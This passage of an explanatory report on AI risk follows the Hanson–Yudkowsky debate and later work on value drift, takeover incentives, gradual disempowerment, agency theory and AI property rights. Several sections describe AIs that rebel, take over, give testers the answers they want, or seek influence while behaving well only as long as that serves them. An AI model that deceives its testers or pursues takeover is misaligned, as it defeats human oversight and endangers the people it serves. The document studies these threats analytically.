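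He offers clearer worries instead. Even the most powerful people might end up with unusually little influence over their own lives. People in the future might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control by coordinating. All of this could happen even if AIs did roughly what their users wanted.

Garfinkel still thinks that AI could turn out much worse by our values than farming did by the values of foragers. He treats this as a separate question from whether we have less freedom to choose the outcome than earlier generations had. He also believes that human biology strongly favours certain values and that AIs need not share this bias, so anyone worried about successors with very different and bad values has good reason to focus on AI.

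He also disagrees with Hanson about what caused past changes in values. In his view, technology and economic life changed first, and values largely followed. People did not take up farming, for example, because they had become fonder of hierarchy or slavery. If the same happens with AI, starting with human-like values will be less reassuring than Hanson suggests, because what an AI economy rewards will matter more in the long run.

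Carlsmith is more sympathetic to Hanson's claim about future humans than to his claim about AIs. He thinks Hanson may exaggerate how much we would horrify the ancient Greeks if they had time to reflect. But he grants Hanson's important and uncomfortable point that, even without AI, human values might drift until the future was worthless from our point of view.

Carlsmith then concludes that if human descendants would also create a worthless future, someone who cares about the future has a reason to influence *their* values too. The comparison gives no reason to be more relaxed about AI. Hanson resists this conclusion, and Carlsmith is uneasy about it because he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with people trying to control those who come after them.

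Carlsmith thinks it proves little if we are glad that the Greeks did not force their values on us. Nearly everyone is glad that the process that made them did not make somebody else, and even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad of this. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks would approve of our values after reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but a good argument might have changed his mind. Hanson can't rely much on this possibility, because he thinks arguments have had only a weak effect on how values change.

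His better argument is that control would require too great a sacrifice. Stopping drift might take a world government, which he considered too difficult and dangerous for now. He told Grace that he feared a civilisation so worried about its descendants that it never let them leave the solar system, since colonists around another star would be beyond its control. He also asked her to imagine people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like. Grace pointed out that people in 1960 did build the computers they wanted at the time.

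Her reply distinguishes between fixing everyone's values for a million years and choosing how to train the next AI, which Hanson tends to treat together. The first would require enormous power over other people. The second requires much less power, and developers cannot avoid it, because any way of training an AI will influence what it wants.

### Hanson's worry about his own culture

Hanson has since become much more worried about value drift among humans. In 2024 he said at Manifest, a forecasting conference, that he was "scared", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*. He argues that the world once had many separate cultures, and those with harmful norms tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Now there are far fewer cultures, each changes quickly from within, and those with harmful norms face much less threat from famine and war. *Considerations on Cultural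 Drift* quotes him as writing that he cannot stay loyal to his culture, "including its key norms and status markers".

His main example is falling birth rates. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he predicts that they will shrink the population and eventually halt innovation. He estimates that the world will make only as much further progress as it would have made in a little over 50 years at earlier rates, unless AIs or ems arrive in time to replace the missing people.

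This worry strengthens one part of Hanson's comparison, because if human culture is already heading for serious trouble, a future without AI is a poor standard for judging a future with it. But it also makes the long history of unchosen change much less reassuring. Hanson now thinks that past drift worked out partly because harsh competition removed the failures, and that this protection is largely gone. The human-likeness of AIs also becomes a problem, since he writes that AIs made in our image would take their norms from the same culture he no longer trusts.

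Hanson hopes that competition among AIs will correct cultural drift. Without regulation, rapid copying would soon push AIs' wages down to subsistence, and groups with bad norms could fail as they did in the past. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* adds that people seem more willing to let capitalism shape the world of AIs than their own. But he thinks people could prevent this correction if they love AIs too much and protect them from the market, or fear them too much and tie them to human culture by law. He considers such laws a drawback of AI safety efforts, and warns that AIs held in something like slavery may eventually revolt.

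The proposed cure undermines his reasons for expecting AIs to resemble us, because AIs will keep less of what they learned from people as competition reshapes their culture. Traits that help a culture spread may also do nothing for the people it leaves behind. One reader asked why anyone would want "more adaptive" AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether.

Hanson's 2008 reply to Shulman gives this objection some support. He wrote that em cultures that could avoid guaranteeing retirement to obsolete ems without suffering many revolts should have "a substantial competitive advantage". An AI culture that stopped paying rent to human retirees might have one too. Suppose, to use the author's own numbers, that one group of AIs pays 1% of its income to human owners and so grows 1% more slowly than a rival that pays nothing. By the time the rival has doubled a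 hundred times, the first group has doubled ninety-nine times and is half as large. If economies double every month, as Hanson once guessed they might, this takes a little over eight years. The group that keeps paying would grow faster only if refusing to pay human owners slowed the rival's growth by more than 1%, for instance because other AIs no longer trusted it with their property.

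## Do an AI's exact values matter only if one AI takes over?

An AI that wanted people to live well might go on paying their rents even if a rival that refused grew slightly faster. Hanson did not think people had to count on such goodwill unless one AI could take over alone. He never set the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. If an AI needs nothing from others and fears nobody, only its own values restrain it.
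2. Courts, rivals, customers and owners also restrain an AI that lives among equals.
3. These outside restraints protect people from AIs with a very wide range of values.
4. Therefore an AI's exact values decide what happens to people only if it can take over alone.

An AI can depend on others to a greater or lesser degree. In *Wrapping Up*, Hanson wrote that a takeover seemed less of a concern if manufacturing was less local, surveillance of technology was stronger, and intelligence had many dimensions. For example, an AI that designs excellent chips but buys them from factories on three continents is still vulnerable if those factories stop selling to it.

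The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose a shop has an honest cashier and a camera over the till. The camera gives the owner a second protection against theft, but the cashier's honesty becomes unimportant only if the camera catches nearly all theft. Similarly, courts and rivals make an AI's values unimportant only if they would stop even an AI with bad values from harming people.

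### Races and rebellions

In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson distinguished two dangers that "friendly AI" could refer to. *Project friendliness* is about how the winners of a race to build AIs or ems treat the losers. *Product friendliness*, which was Yudkowsky's concern, is about whether the AIs cooperate with their makers or rebel.

Hanson began with Imperial, a board game that looks like a First World War game but casts the players as bankers who lend money to the warring nations. A player whose nation comes under threat can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson suggested that AI projects could similarly reduce conflict by buying shares in each other. Suppose two firms' owners each hold 40% of the other firm. If one firm earns 100 and the other earns nothing, the losing firm's owners still receive 40. Projects could also merge or share information, and leaks and common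 standards would narrow the gap between them without any agreement. He thought these remedies would fail mainly because of distrust.

Hanson expected companies to have fairly strong reasons to prevent their own AIs from rebelling, unless an AI could be extremely destructive. Its maker might then receive most of the gains from success but bear only part of the losses from failure. For example, suppose a launch earns a company 10 and has a 2% chance of causing damage of 1,000, of which the company can pay only 100. The company's expected loss is 2, so it launches, although the total expected damage is 20. Hanson accepted that this might justify wider regulation. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any plausible harm. Insurers who feared a large claim would then test the AI and slow its development if necessary.

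Buying shares in a rival AI firm gives little protection against a rebellion by that firm's AI. If the AI seizes the firm's assets, the shares become worthless to everyone who owns them.

### Can tests on a weak AI show what a strong one will want?

Hanson thought product friendliness would fail mainly through poor judgement, when developers believed they had an AI more firmly under control than they did. If all projects took the danger seriously, he wrote, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow down enough to track progress. The remaining danger came from the most overconfident project leaders, and he suggested that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help produce a consensus that such leaders would believe.

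Yudkowsky replied that this would not work. The AI would have to change itself a billion times in a row without altering its final goals. Those goals would also have to be exactly right, because omitting or distorting a single one could produce a dystopia instead of a utopia. Tests are a good guide to later behaviour only if later situations resemble the tests, and he did not think they would. A clerk who has never stolen from a till with $200 in it might still steal if they ran the bank and nobody could audit it.

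It would be hard to get the assurance Yudkowsky wanted from testing, even if later situations did resemble the tests. Suppose each change has the same small chance of altering the AI's goals, and testers watch a million changes without seeing an alteration. They can then be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 3 in a million. At 3 in a million, the next billion changes would alter the goals about 3,000 times. To be equally confident that a billion changes carried no more than a 10% risk of any alteration, testers would have to watch about 28 billion changes without seeing one. These figures are this report's, not Yudkowsky's, but they help explain why he wanted a mathematical guarantee about how an AI chooses its actions.

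Hanson asked why testing and monitoring AIs as they passed through near-human levels would reveal nothing about what they would want later. He also asked why it would not be enough to convince other people that the problem was so hard, since they would then help solve it and avoid building such an AI until it was solved. Six days later, Yudkowsky wrote that testing could not guarantee an AI had acquired the intended values, but he gave this in a list of his positions, without an argument for it.

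Hanson's question is a good one if AIs improve gradually, because testers then don't have to predict the effect of a billion changes. They can test again after every thousand, and if they find that an AI's goals have changed, its owners, the courts and other AIs may still be strong enough to stop it. But if an AI can outgrow everyone in a few weeks, it may be too powerful for anyone to stop by the time a test shows that its goals have changed.

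Even in gradual testing, an AI may give the answers its testers want. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, another page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns against relying on promises AIs make while they are young. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can flourish permanently only if at least some AIs or their successors actually want flourishing people around.

### Who should prepare for a takeover?

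On 15 December 2008, in "Not Taking Over the World", Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a ring on a pedestal with a dozen people standing around it. Whoever took it first would become invincible. If the group could not make a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, Hanson would grab it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him first. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully and look for advisers.

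Yudkowsky considered this an evasion and asked what advice Hanson himself would give. Hanson answered that he had no objection to Yudkowsky's plans for such a ring and agreed that "someone should be working on such plans", even if the chance of needing them was rather small. He objected only that people who overestimated that chance would neglect other important futures. He also asked whether the thinking could wait until the problem appeared, because having to answer an unlikely problem now would take a lot of resources.

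Hanson therefore accepted that somebody should work out in advance what a dominant AI ought to want. By 2017 far more people were working on AI risk. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson (2017) argued that a local takeover was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk so early. The only other reason he recognized was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, which he thought very hard and perhaps not worth attempting.

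Hanson compared AIs to organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and he thought them smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world. Outsiders rarely approve an organisation's actions in advance or know its motives in detail. But they can sue a firm that harms them, stop dealing with it, punish it informally for breaking social norms, or exclude it from political alliances. Hanson saw no clear reason why these methods should stop working on organisations that used advanced AI. He thought the people who built such systems should worry about losing control of them, but everyone else could mostly wait and deal with problems later.

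Hanson added a Twitter poll under the post that offered three reasons for making AI risk a priority: one AI takes over, values drift, or property rights fail. Property rights could fail in a world of many AIs. Hanson evidently knew that some people feared this, but in the post he gives little reason to rule it out beyond the record of human organisations. Those organisations depend on human staff, who can refuse an order or report a crime.

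A commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson's post, gave the example of the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He did not think foom highly likely, but he still considered it urgent to work on alignment, which means getting AIs to pursue the goals people intend.

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that he had not heard many new reasons for early work on AI risk to replace the foom argument. He compared such work to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. At the time he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, which removes most of his case for waiting but does not settle whether law and rivals can restrain AIs.

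### One AI or many, caring or indifferent

The table compares what might happen to people in four cases. For simplicity, it assumes that all the AIs in a population have similar attitudes to people.

| | AIs that care about people | AIs that are indifferent to people |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant AI** | People could live very well, but nobody could correct a mistake in the AI's values. | Hanson and Yudkowsky both see grave danger. |
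| **Many AIs** | People could live very well if competition did not change what the AIs wanted. | Hanson expects law to protect people. Yudkowsky expects the AIs to exclude them. |

To build a single AI that cared about people, somebody would have to decide what caring about them meant. Yudkowsky wanted to derive the AI's values from what the whole human species would want after reflection, rather than from the programmers' personal opinions. Hanson replied that this was still the builders' choice, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under such an AI as an act of war.

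Even if many AIs start out caring, they might not stay that way. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge discussed the writer Scott Alexander's worry that intense competition among agents that copy themselves very quickly would wear away any values that don't help them compete.

Hanson's claim requires the two outcomes for many AIs to be similar, at least for people's survival and property. The joint exclusion that Yudkowsky expected would make them very different. Their real disagreement is therefore about the case of many indifferent AIs, so Hanson can't assume his conclusion about it.

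Real populations of AIs would probably be mixed. *The Polarity Problem* considers a case where every new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single dominant AI would then have a 10% chance of sharing them, while in a large population, about a tenth of the AIs almost certainly would. If those AIs could bargain for people or defend them in court, each AI's exact values would matter less than the share of AIs with humanity's values.

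Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this reasoning. If developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, they write, people might hope that the good ones would strike a deal that got them a tenth of the universe. But they think developers are nowhere near a 10% success rate. If each AI had a 0.1% chance of caring about people, there would still be a 37% chance that none of a thousand independently designed AIs did.

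### Grace's objection

Even if law kept people safe among indifferent AIs, they might live much better among AIs that cared about them, as Katja Grace objected in her reply to Hanson's 2009 post on law and values.

The AIs' values would matter most to people who own nothing, because only AIs that wanted them to live well would have a reason to feed them.

Grace nevertheless thought law would and should get more attention than values, because people can check whether an AI follows a rule more easily than they can check its values. Someone playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make. If people can't predict how a very capable AI will pursue a goal, they will also find it hard to tell from its actions whether it has that goal. Grace gave the example of an inspector who can find out, with some effort, whether a company's workers get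 the toilet breaks the law requires, but for whom it is virtually impossible to tell whether the company's policy on breaks is as close as possible to the best one by some agreed set of values.

Giving an AI all human values may be the best protection for its programmer. Other people have to trust the programmer's competence and good intentions, so they need simpler promises that they can verify. Grace concluded that values may matter most if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has any say, and that rules matter more if the rest of humanity still has a say. Her conclusion is close to Hanson's, but it depends on people being able to detect and respond to broken rules.

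If AIs ran the courts and the police, their values would affect whether anyone enforced the rules. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, argue that society should give far more attention to AIs' character, such as how honest, obedient or altruistic they are. One of their examples, in the version titled *AI character is a big deal*, is whether AIs refuse to help with a coup. A general who wants to overthrow a government today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. If obedient AIs did those jobs, the general could end the rule of law even if no AI wanted power for itself.

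MacAskill and Davidson also imagine two rival countries whose AIs follow a constitution that both sides have negotiated and can verify. Each country knows what the other's AIs will refuse to do, so the weaker one doesn't have to fear that the other will use AI to overthrow its government. In this example, the countries achieve peace partly by agreeing on the AIs' values, which Hanson treated as an alternative to relying on law.

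### Many copies with one flaw

Thousands of firms can own copies of the same AI model. Each copy may have its own customers and bank account, so the economy can look competitive. But if training gave the model a flaw, every copy has it, and similar circumstances may trigger it in all of them.

Suppose a model has learned to treat a property claim as abandoned if the owner does not answer a query within a minute. The copy that manages the land registry cancels a woman's title while she is asleep. The copy that advises her bank accepts the change, and the copy that hears her appeal sees nothing wrong. She loses her land even though the copies have not conspired and none of them wants it. Courts and rivals restrain an AI only if they would object to what it does.

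Copying also weakens the advantage of having many AIs described in *The Polarity Problem*, which is that at least one is more likely to share humanity's values. With 50 independently designed AIs, each with a 10% chance of sharing those values, the chance that none does is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If a million AIs are all copies of three models, the chance that none does is 0.9^3, or about 73%.

Differences between AIs can help people even when none of the AIs has the right values. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a person who deals with several AIs, each with different wrong aims. They find that competition among the AIs can serve this person well if a weighted average of the AIs' aims comes close to the person's own. In symbols, if U is what the person wants and A₁, A₂ and so on are what the AIs want, the condition is

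U ≈ w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. For example, suppose a buyer cares equally about a house's price and its light. One AI adviser cares only about price and another only about light. Neither shares the buyer's aims, but an equal mixture of theirs does. The condition becomes easier to meet as more varied AIs become available.

The same condition shows why variety alone does not solve Yudkowsky's problem. If no AI gives any weight to whether people survive, no weighted average of their aims does either, so even AIs with very different aims may have nothing to offer people.

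AI companies now write a document, often called a constitution, that sets out the values they want their AIs to have, and they use it in training. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* argues that each company should instead build many kinds of AI from many constitutions, partly to reduce risk. If one constitution contained a serious mistake, AIs trained on the others might notice and resist its effects. But different constitutions would not remove a flaw that came from a training method all the AIs shared.

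Hanson's remedies for a race between projects, shared information and common standards, could make this problem worse. They keep any one project from getting far ahead, which makes a local takeover less likely. But they also make the projects' AIs more alike, so a mistake in a widely used component could affect nearly all of them at once.

### Values and the temptation to take over

An AI's values also affect whether it tries to take over in the first place. Suppose it gets N from living peacefully with others, T from a successful takeover and F from a failed one. If it simply maximises what it expects to get, it will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above

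(N − F) / (T − F)

In Yudkowsky's example from 2008, an AI gets 10 from trade and 1,000 from taking everything. If failure leaves it with nothing, it will try to take everything whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If courts and rivals can punish a failed attempt severely enough to make failure worth −90, the threshold rises to about 9%. An AI that likes the existing world much better, and gets 900 from leaving it alone, will not try unless its chance is above 90%, even without the punishment. The −90 and the 900 are the author's additions to Yudkowsky's numbers.

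Law and values can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An AI that is fairly content sharing the world with people does not need exactly human values to be safe, provided that others can make a takeover difficult. But an AI that is certain to succeed will attempt a takeover even for a slight gain, unless it objects to takeover on principle.

A weaker version of Hanson's claim holds. As long as many independently designed AIs share power and the law they enforce still covers people, one AI with bad values need not cause a catastrophe, because the others can stop it. People can then accept AIs with many different aims, provided enough of them will defend human rights, either because they care about people or because they fear for their own property. But if nearly all the AIs are indifferent to people and see no danger to themselves in robbing people, spreading power among more AIs will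 not help.

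## Can people lose control while every law is obeyed?

People could lose most of their influence even if no AI decided to rob them or take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen while elections continue, courts stay open and owners keep legal title to their property. The term means that people lose influence step by step as AIs replace them in work, government and culture.

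Governments, markets and culture have served people as well as they have partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it has mattered more that none of these systems could run without people. A government that starves its farmers and soldiers soon has no food and no army. The pressure this puts on governments to look after people is easy to overlook because every country so far has had it. If AIs supply the work, the taxes and the soldiers, that pressure weakens, even if nobody attacks anyone.

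### When governments and markets no longer need people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. Most people have money to spend because they can work, so firms have to make things people want. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas mostly work for their own benefit, yet together they get a cup to anyone with a few dollars. If AIs did all this work, most people would lose the wages that pay for the coffee.

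Each firm would have good reasons to keep replacing people with AIs. It can copy an AI worker in minutes and owes it no minimum wage or pension. A firm whose human managers check every decision would lose customers to a faster rival. Fewer students will train as accountants if they think AIs will soon do the accounting, so firms will also have fewer people to hire.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. This could happen if AIs outbid them for land and energy, or if suppliers stopped making goods that only people buy.

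Governments have depended on people to pay taxes and enforce orders. The rulers of "rentier states", which live on oil or other income from outside, need little tax from citizens and can use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal, so they have little reason to listen to the public. A government that lived on taxes from AI firms might have just as little reason to listen to its voters. Even dictators have needed human police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police might not refuse.

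Ministers might also ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Laws could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI to understand them. People would still vote, but their votes would have less effect on what the government did.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AIs can write, share and read without people, so a harmful idea might outlast its human believers. A small early example is Sydney, the moody, sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

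Human culture could also flourish while losing its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, but whose communities remain marginal within modern states.

### How one loss speeds up the next

Governments regulate firms and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes.

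Even a good remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens lose influence over the government because it no longer depends on their taxes. The government also gains influence over them, since they now depend on it for their food.

A land tax shows how far this could go without a crime. In the author's example, a retired teacher owns the plot under her house and lives on her savings. The plot would rent for $10,000 a year, and she pays a tenth of that in land tax. AI-run firms then come to earn most of the country's income. They want land for data centres and solar panels, so the plot's rental value rises to $1 million a year. Her income rises to $150,000.

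By now AI-run firms also pay for most of the lobbying, and AIs draft most of the ministry's bills. The firms propose a 90% land tax and lower taxes on profits. They point out that a land tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, which is why many economists like it. The legislature passes the bill.

| | Rental value of plot | Land tax | Her other income | Left after tax if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
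| At first, 10% tax | $10,000 | $1,000 | $30,000 | $29,000 |
| After AI firms want the land, 10% tax | $1 million | $100,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| After the new law, 90% tax | $1 million | $900,000 | $150,000 | −$750,000 |

She has to move. If she rents the plot to a data centre, she keeps $100,000 after tax and has $250,000 in total, which would rent only a quarter of a plot like hers. If she sells, a buyer who wants a 5% return will pay about $2 million, compared with $18 million before the new law. She has lost most of the value of her land, although the legislature, the tax office and the courts have all followed the rules.

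The effect on people in general depends on how the government spends the money. If it shares the revenue among citizens, those who own no land could gain a lot. If it builds power stations for AI firms, nearly everyone loses.

Such a tax also avoids raising the AIs' fear of being robbed next. It applies to AI landowners at the same rate, so no AI has to wonder whether the law singles out its group. The tax could even be public, clear, stable and general, as Hadfield and Weingast thought good law should be. AIs that owned a lot of land might still oppose it, and so might AIs that expected others to use the same method against them. Their opposition would protect people only as long as enough AIs had their wealth in the same kinds of property as people did.

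Hanson's 2009 exception for immigrants who can vote covers only part of this danger, because AIs that write bills and pay for campaigns might not need votes.

### Christiano's story and Hanson's reply

Paul Christiano had described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (March 2019). The first half of his story concerns goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder to learn how to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants, because nobody can quickly check the result. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them.

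Christiano expected that as AIs got better at reaching measured targets, those targets would drift away from what people care about. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was having the effect they wanted. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would become too complicated for them, and they would give it to AIs with measured targets of their own.

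In the second half of Christiano's account, some AIs want influence for its own sake. Training would favour them, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. They would behave well as long as that helped them gain it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many might stop cooperating at once, and people might be unable to recover. Christiano also thought people could lose control without bloodshed. A general might give an order and find that the automated army ignored it. He added that AIs seeking influence could operate entirely within the law.

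Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear did not fit the research on principals and agents. A *principal* pays an *agent* to act on the principal's behalf, as an investor pays a fund manager. The agent knows and does things the principal can't see, so the principal may have to pay more than the work costs the agent. Economists call the extra payment an *agency rent*.

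A standard model, with the author's numbers, shows where the rent comes from. An owner hires an adviser for a project worth 100 if it succeeds. If the adviser works hard, which costs the adviser 10, the chance of success is 80%. If the adviser slacks, it is 30%. The owner sees only whether the project succeeds, pays a bonus b if it does, and cannot fine the adviser if it doesn't. The adviser works hard only if

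0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.3b

so the bonus must be at least 20. On average the owner pays 16 for work that costs the adviser 10, which gives the adviser a rent of 6. The owner keeps 80 − 16 = 64.

If a more capable adviser does everything on ten times the scale, the rent rises to 60, but the owner's gain rises to 640. Hanson thought it plausible that benefits and losses would grow together like this as AIs improved. On his reading, Christiano's argument required losses to grow so much faster than benefits that people ended up far worse off than before.

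Hanson wrote that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they do, results are noisier, or agents can coordinate more easily. He knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble if everything else stays the same. In many economic models, agents are perfectly rational and still earn only modest rents. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse by choosing more capable advisers.

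Christiano thought his story required only ordinary rents, which AIs could earn for years and use to gain influence. The adviser in the example might spend the 60 on a lobbyist, and the model leaves out any harm the lobbying later does to the owner. Hanson accepted that AIs might save what they earned and together eventually control most capital. He called this a well-known concern, but a different one from Christiano's.

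The models also limit what agents can do. The adviser can work or slack, but can't forge the accounts, bribe a judge or get the legislature to change contract law. Perfect rationality adds little danger under these rules, because the agent can still choose only from the actions the model allows. Economists have very rarely modelled a principal who is less capable than the agent. Most of their models also assume that courts enforce every contract, so they are of little use for studying agents who can influence the courts.

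Edward V of England is a real case like Hanson's example, but one that ended badly. He was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, who governed for him as Lord Protector, took the throne within three months, and Edward disappeared. The case shows how much an employer today relies on courts that the agent does not control. One case can't show that capable advisers are more dangerous on average, especially since adult kings have also lost their thrones to ministers.

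Hanson thought that anyone who expected AIs to be a radical exception to this research should have to argue for it. That is a reasonable answer to someone who claims to know that a catastrophe will follow, but a weaker reason for confidence, because few economists have studied the case in question. The theory can still help with less extreme problems. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines it with the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to analyse AI agents that carry out tasks with little human involvement.

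### Could people hire AIs and keep the vote?

Hanson's child monarch could also hire some advisers to watch the others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, relies on a similar possibility. If AIs do what their users want, an owner can hire one to invest, another to read new bills and a third to warn of any loss of influence. The response argues that gradual disempowerment is convincing mainly where AIs have the wrong goals or a few people end up with most of the power. Letting well-intentioned AIs make decisions could even increase people's control, it argues, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It also argues that people could respond to problems as they emerged.

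The teacher's AI would have read the tax bill the day it was published and told her what it would cost her. It could have found a million other homeowners in the same position and organised a campaign. AI-run firms can't vote, so they would have needed many people to support the bill or ignore it.

California offers some evidence that such a campaign can work. House prices there rose quickly in the 1970s, and property taxes rose with them. In 1978 voters approved Proposition 13, an amendment to the state constitution that limited the tax to about 1% of a property's assessed value and let that value rise by no more than 2% a year until the property was sold. Homeowners recognised the threat and outvoted the other side, and they could rely on human officials to obey the result.

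*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes special corporations through which AIs would do business, also relies on voters. Voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors, let an AI-run corporation grow only if it had a good record, or require developers to train AIs in more varied ways. Taxing AIs might do less economic harm than taxing people, because people may work less when their taxes rise, while an AI may have no use for leisure.

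Kulveit answered the optimistic response by arguing that many AIs would work for institutions, whose interests can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. The British tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Citizens who "owned" an AI economy might end up in the same position.

The comparison supports Kulveit's side less than it seems to, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave way knowing what had happened to these two. If people lost power in a similar way, there might be open conflicts in which they could recognise the danger and resist.

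David Duvenaud, another of the paper's co-authors, argued on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that ordinary competition could produce a race to the bottom even if each person's AI was perfectly loyal. A minister's AI might warn that automating the army would weaken citizens' influence, but add that a neighbouring country had already automated its own. If loyal AIs in both countries gave the same advice, both could give up their human soldiers even though they would prefer to keep them.

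Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, finds it hard to see how people could escape such competition without a world government, strong cooperation among many states, or defences so good that a country could ignore its rivals. Assadi concedes this despite sharing much of Hanson's confidence in property rights. Those rights may survive the competition even if it leads to an outcome nobody would have chosen.

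Losing wages also makes any later mistake more serious. A worker can earn more after losing their savings, but a retiree whose pension disappears may go hungry. People who can no longer earn a living have less time to find out whether a remedy works.

### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when something frightens them. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that slows it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expected AIs to take over the government might strike, vote for a ban or attack data centres long before AIs had much power. He calls a sudden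 break in society caused by such expectations a "social singularity".

In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience, a sign that the public is at least hearing about the danger. But Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that AI firms could use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Christiano also expected popular demands for reform, but thought many would be poorly directed and that countries which slowed down would fall behind. Still, Jedlička has good reason to say that the outcome is less predictable than a steady decline, because conflict could stop the decline or make governments hurry to automate their armies.

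It also matters whether people could regain what they had lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. Depending on AIs or handing over decisions for a while does not meet that definition. In the teacher's case, a new legislature could repeal the land tax. The loss would become permanent only if voters could no longer elect such a legislature, or if the AIs that ran the tax office ignored the repeal.

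### What law can do when its makers change

A court that enforces the 90% land tax is doing its job, so the law has not failed as it does when a judge takes a bribe or a soldier seizes a farm. Courts protect owners from people who break the law, but much less from people who can lawfully change it.

Constitutions can make some changes harder. The American constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, though courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking. California's limit is more specific and would have protected the teacher. But people have to interpret and enforce such limits, and a large enough majority can amend them. If AIs interpreted and enforced the limits and had most of the influence over amendments, the limits would protect people only as long as the AIs had reasons to keep them.

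Hanson argues that AIs have a reason to keep the law because they need it for trade. That law includes the procedures for changing it. An AI that had never broken a law could campaign for the land tax, accept defeat in the legislature, try again the next year, and pay the tax if it passed. Respect for law would stop the AI from stealing the teacher's plot, but not from trying to make it too expensive for her to keep.

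Law can still do a good deal before the lawmakers change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AIs may own, and taxing AI income to support people. They also want laws that people can understand and AI delegates that represent people faithfully. A country could also ban political spending by AI-run firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each gives up some of the wealth AIs could produce, and firms and countries will be tempted to avoid that cost. Such limits would be easiest to pass while governments still needed people's work and taxes.

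## Would giving AIs property and contract rights make people safer?

Kulveit and colleagues would limit what AIs may own, at least for a while. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if AIs could own things. They want the law to give capable AIs the private-law rights that corporations already have, so that AIs could make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harmed them. Their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. The final version appeared in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026.

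Hanson asked why AIs would keep laws they already live under. Salib and Goldstein start earlier, with today's AIs, which are the property of the companies that make them and so have no rights to lose by breaking the law.

### The game without rights

The argument applies to AIs that plan ahead, have somewhat different goals from people, and are moderately powerful. It doesn't apply to weaker AIs, because their owners can switch them off at will, or to much stronger ones, because they could defeat everybody with almost no losses and would have no need to bargain.

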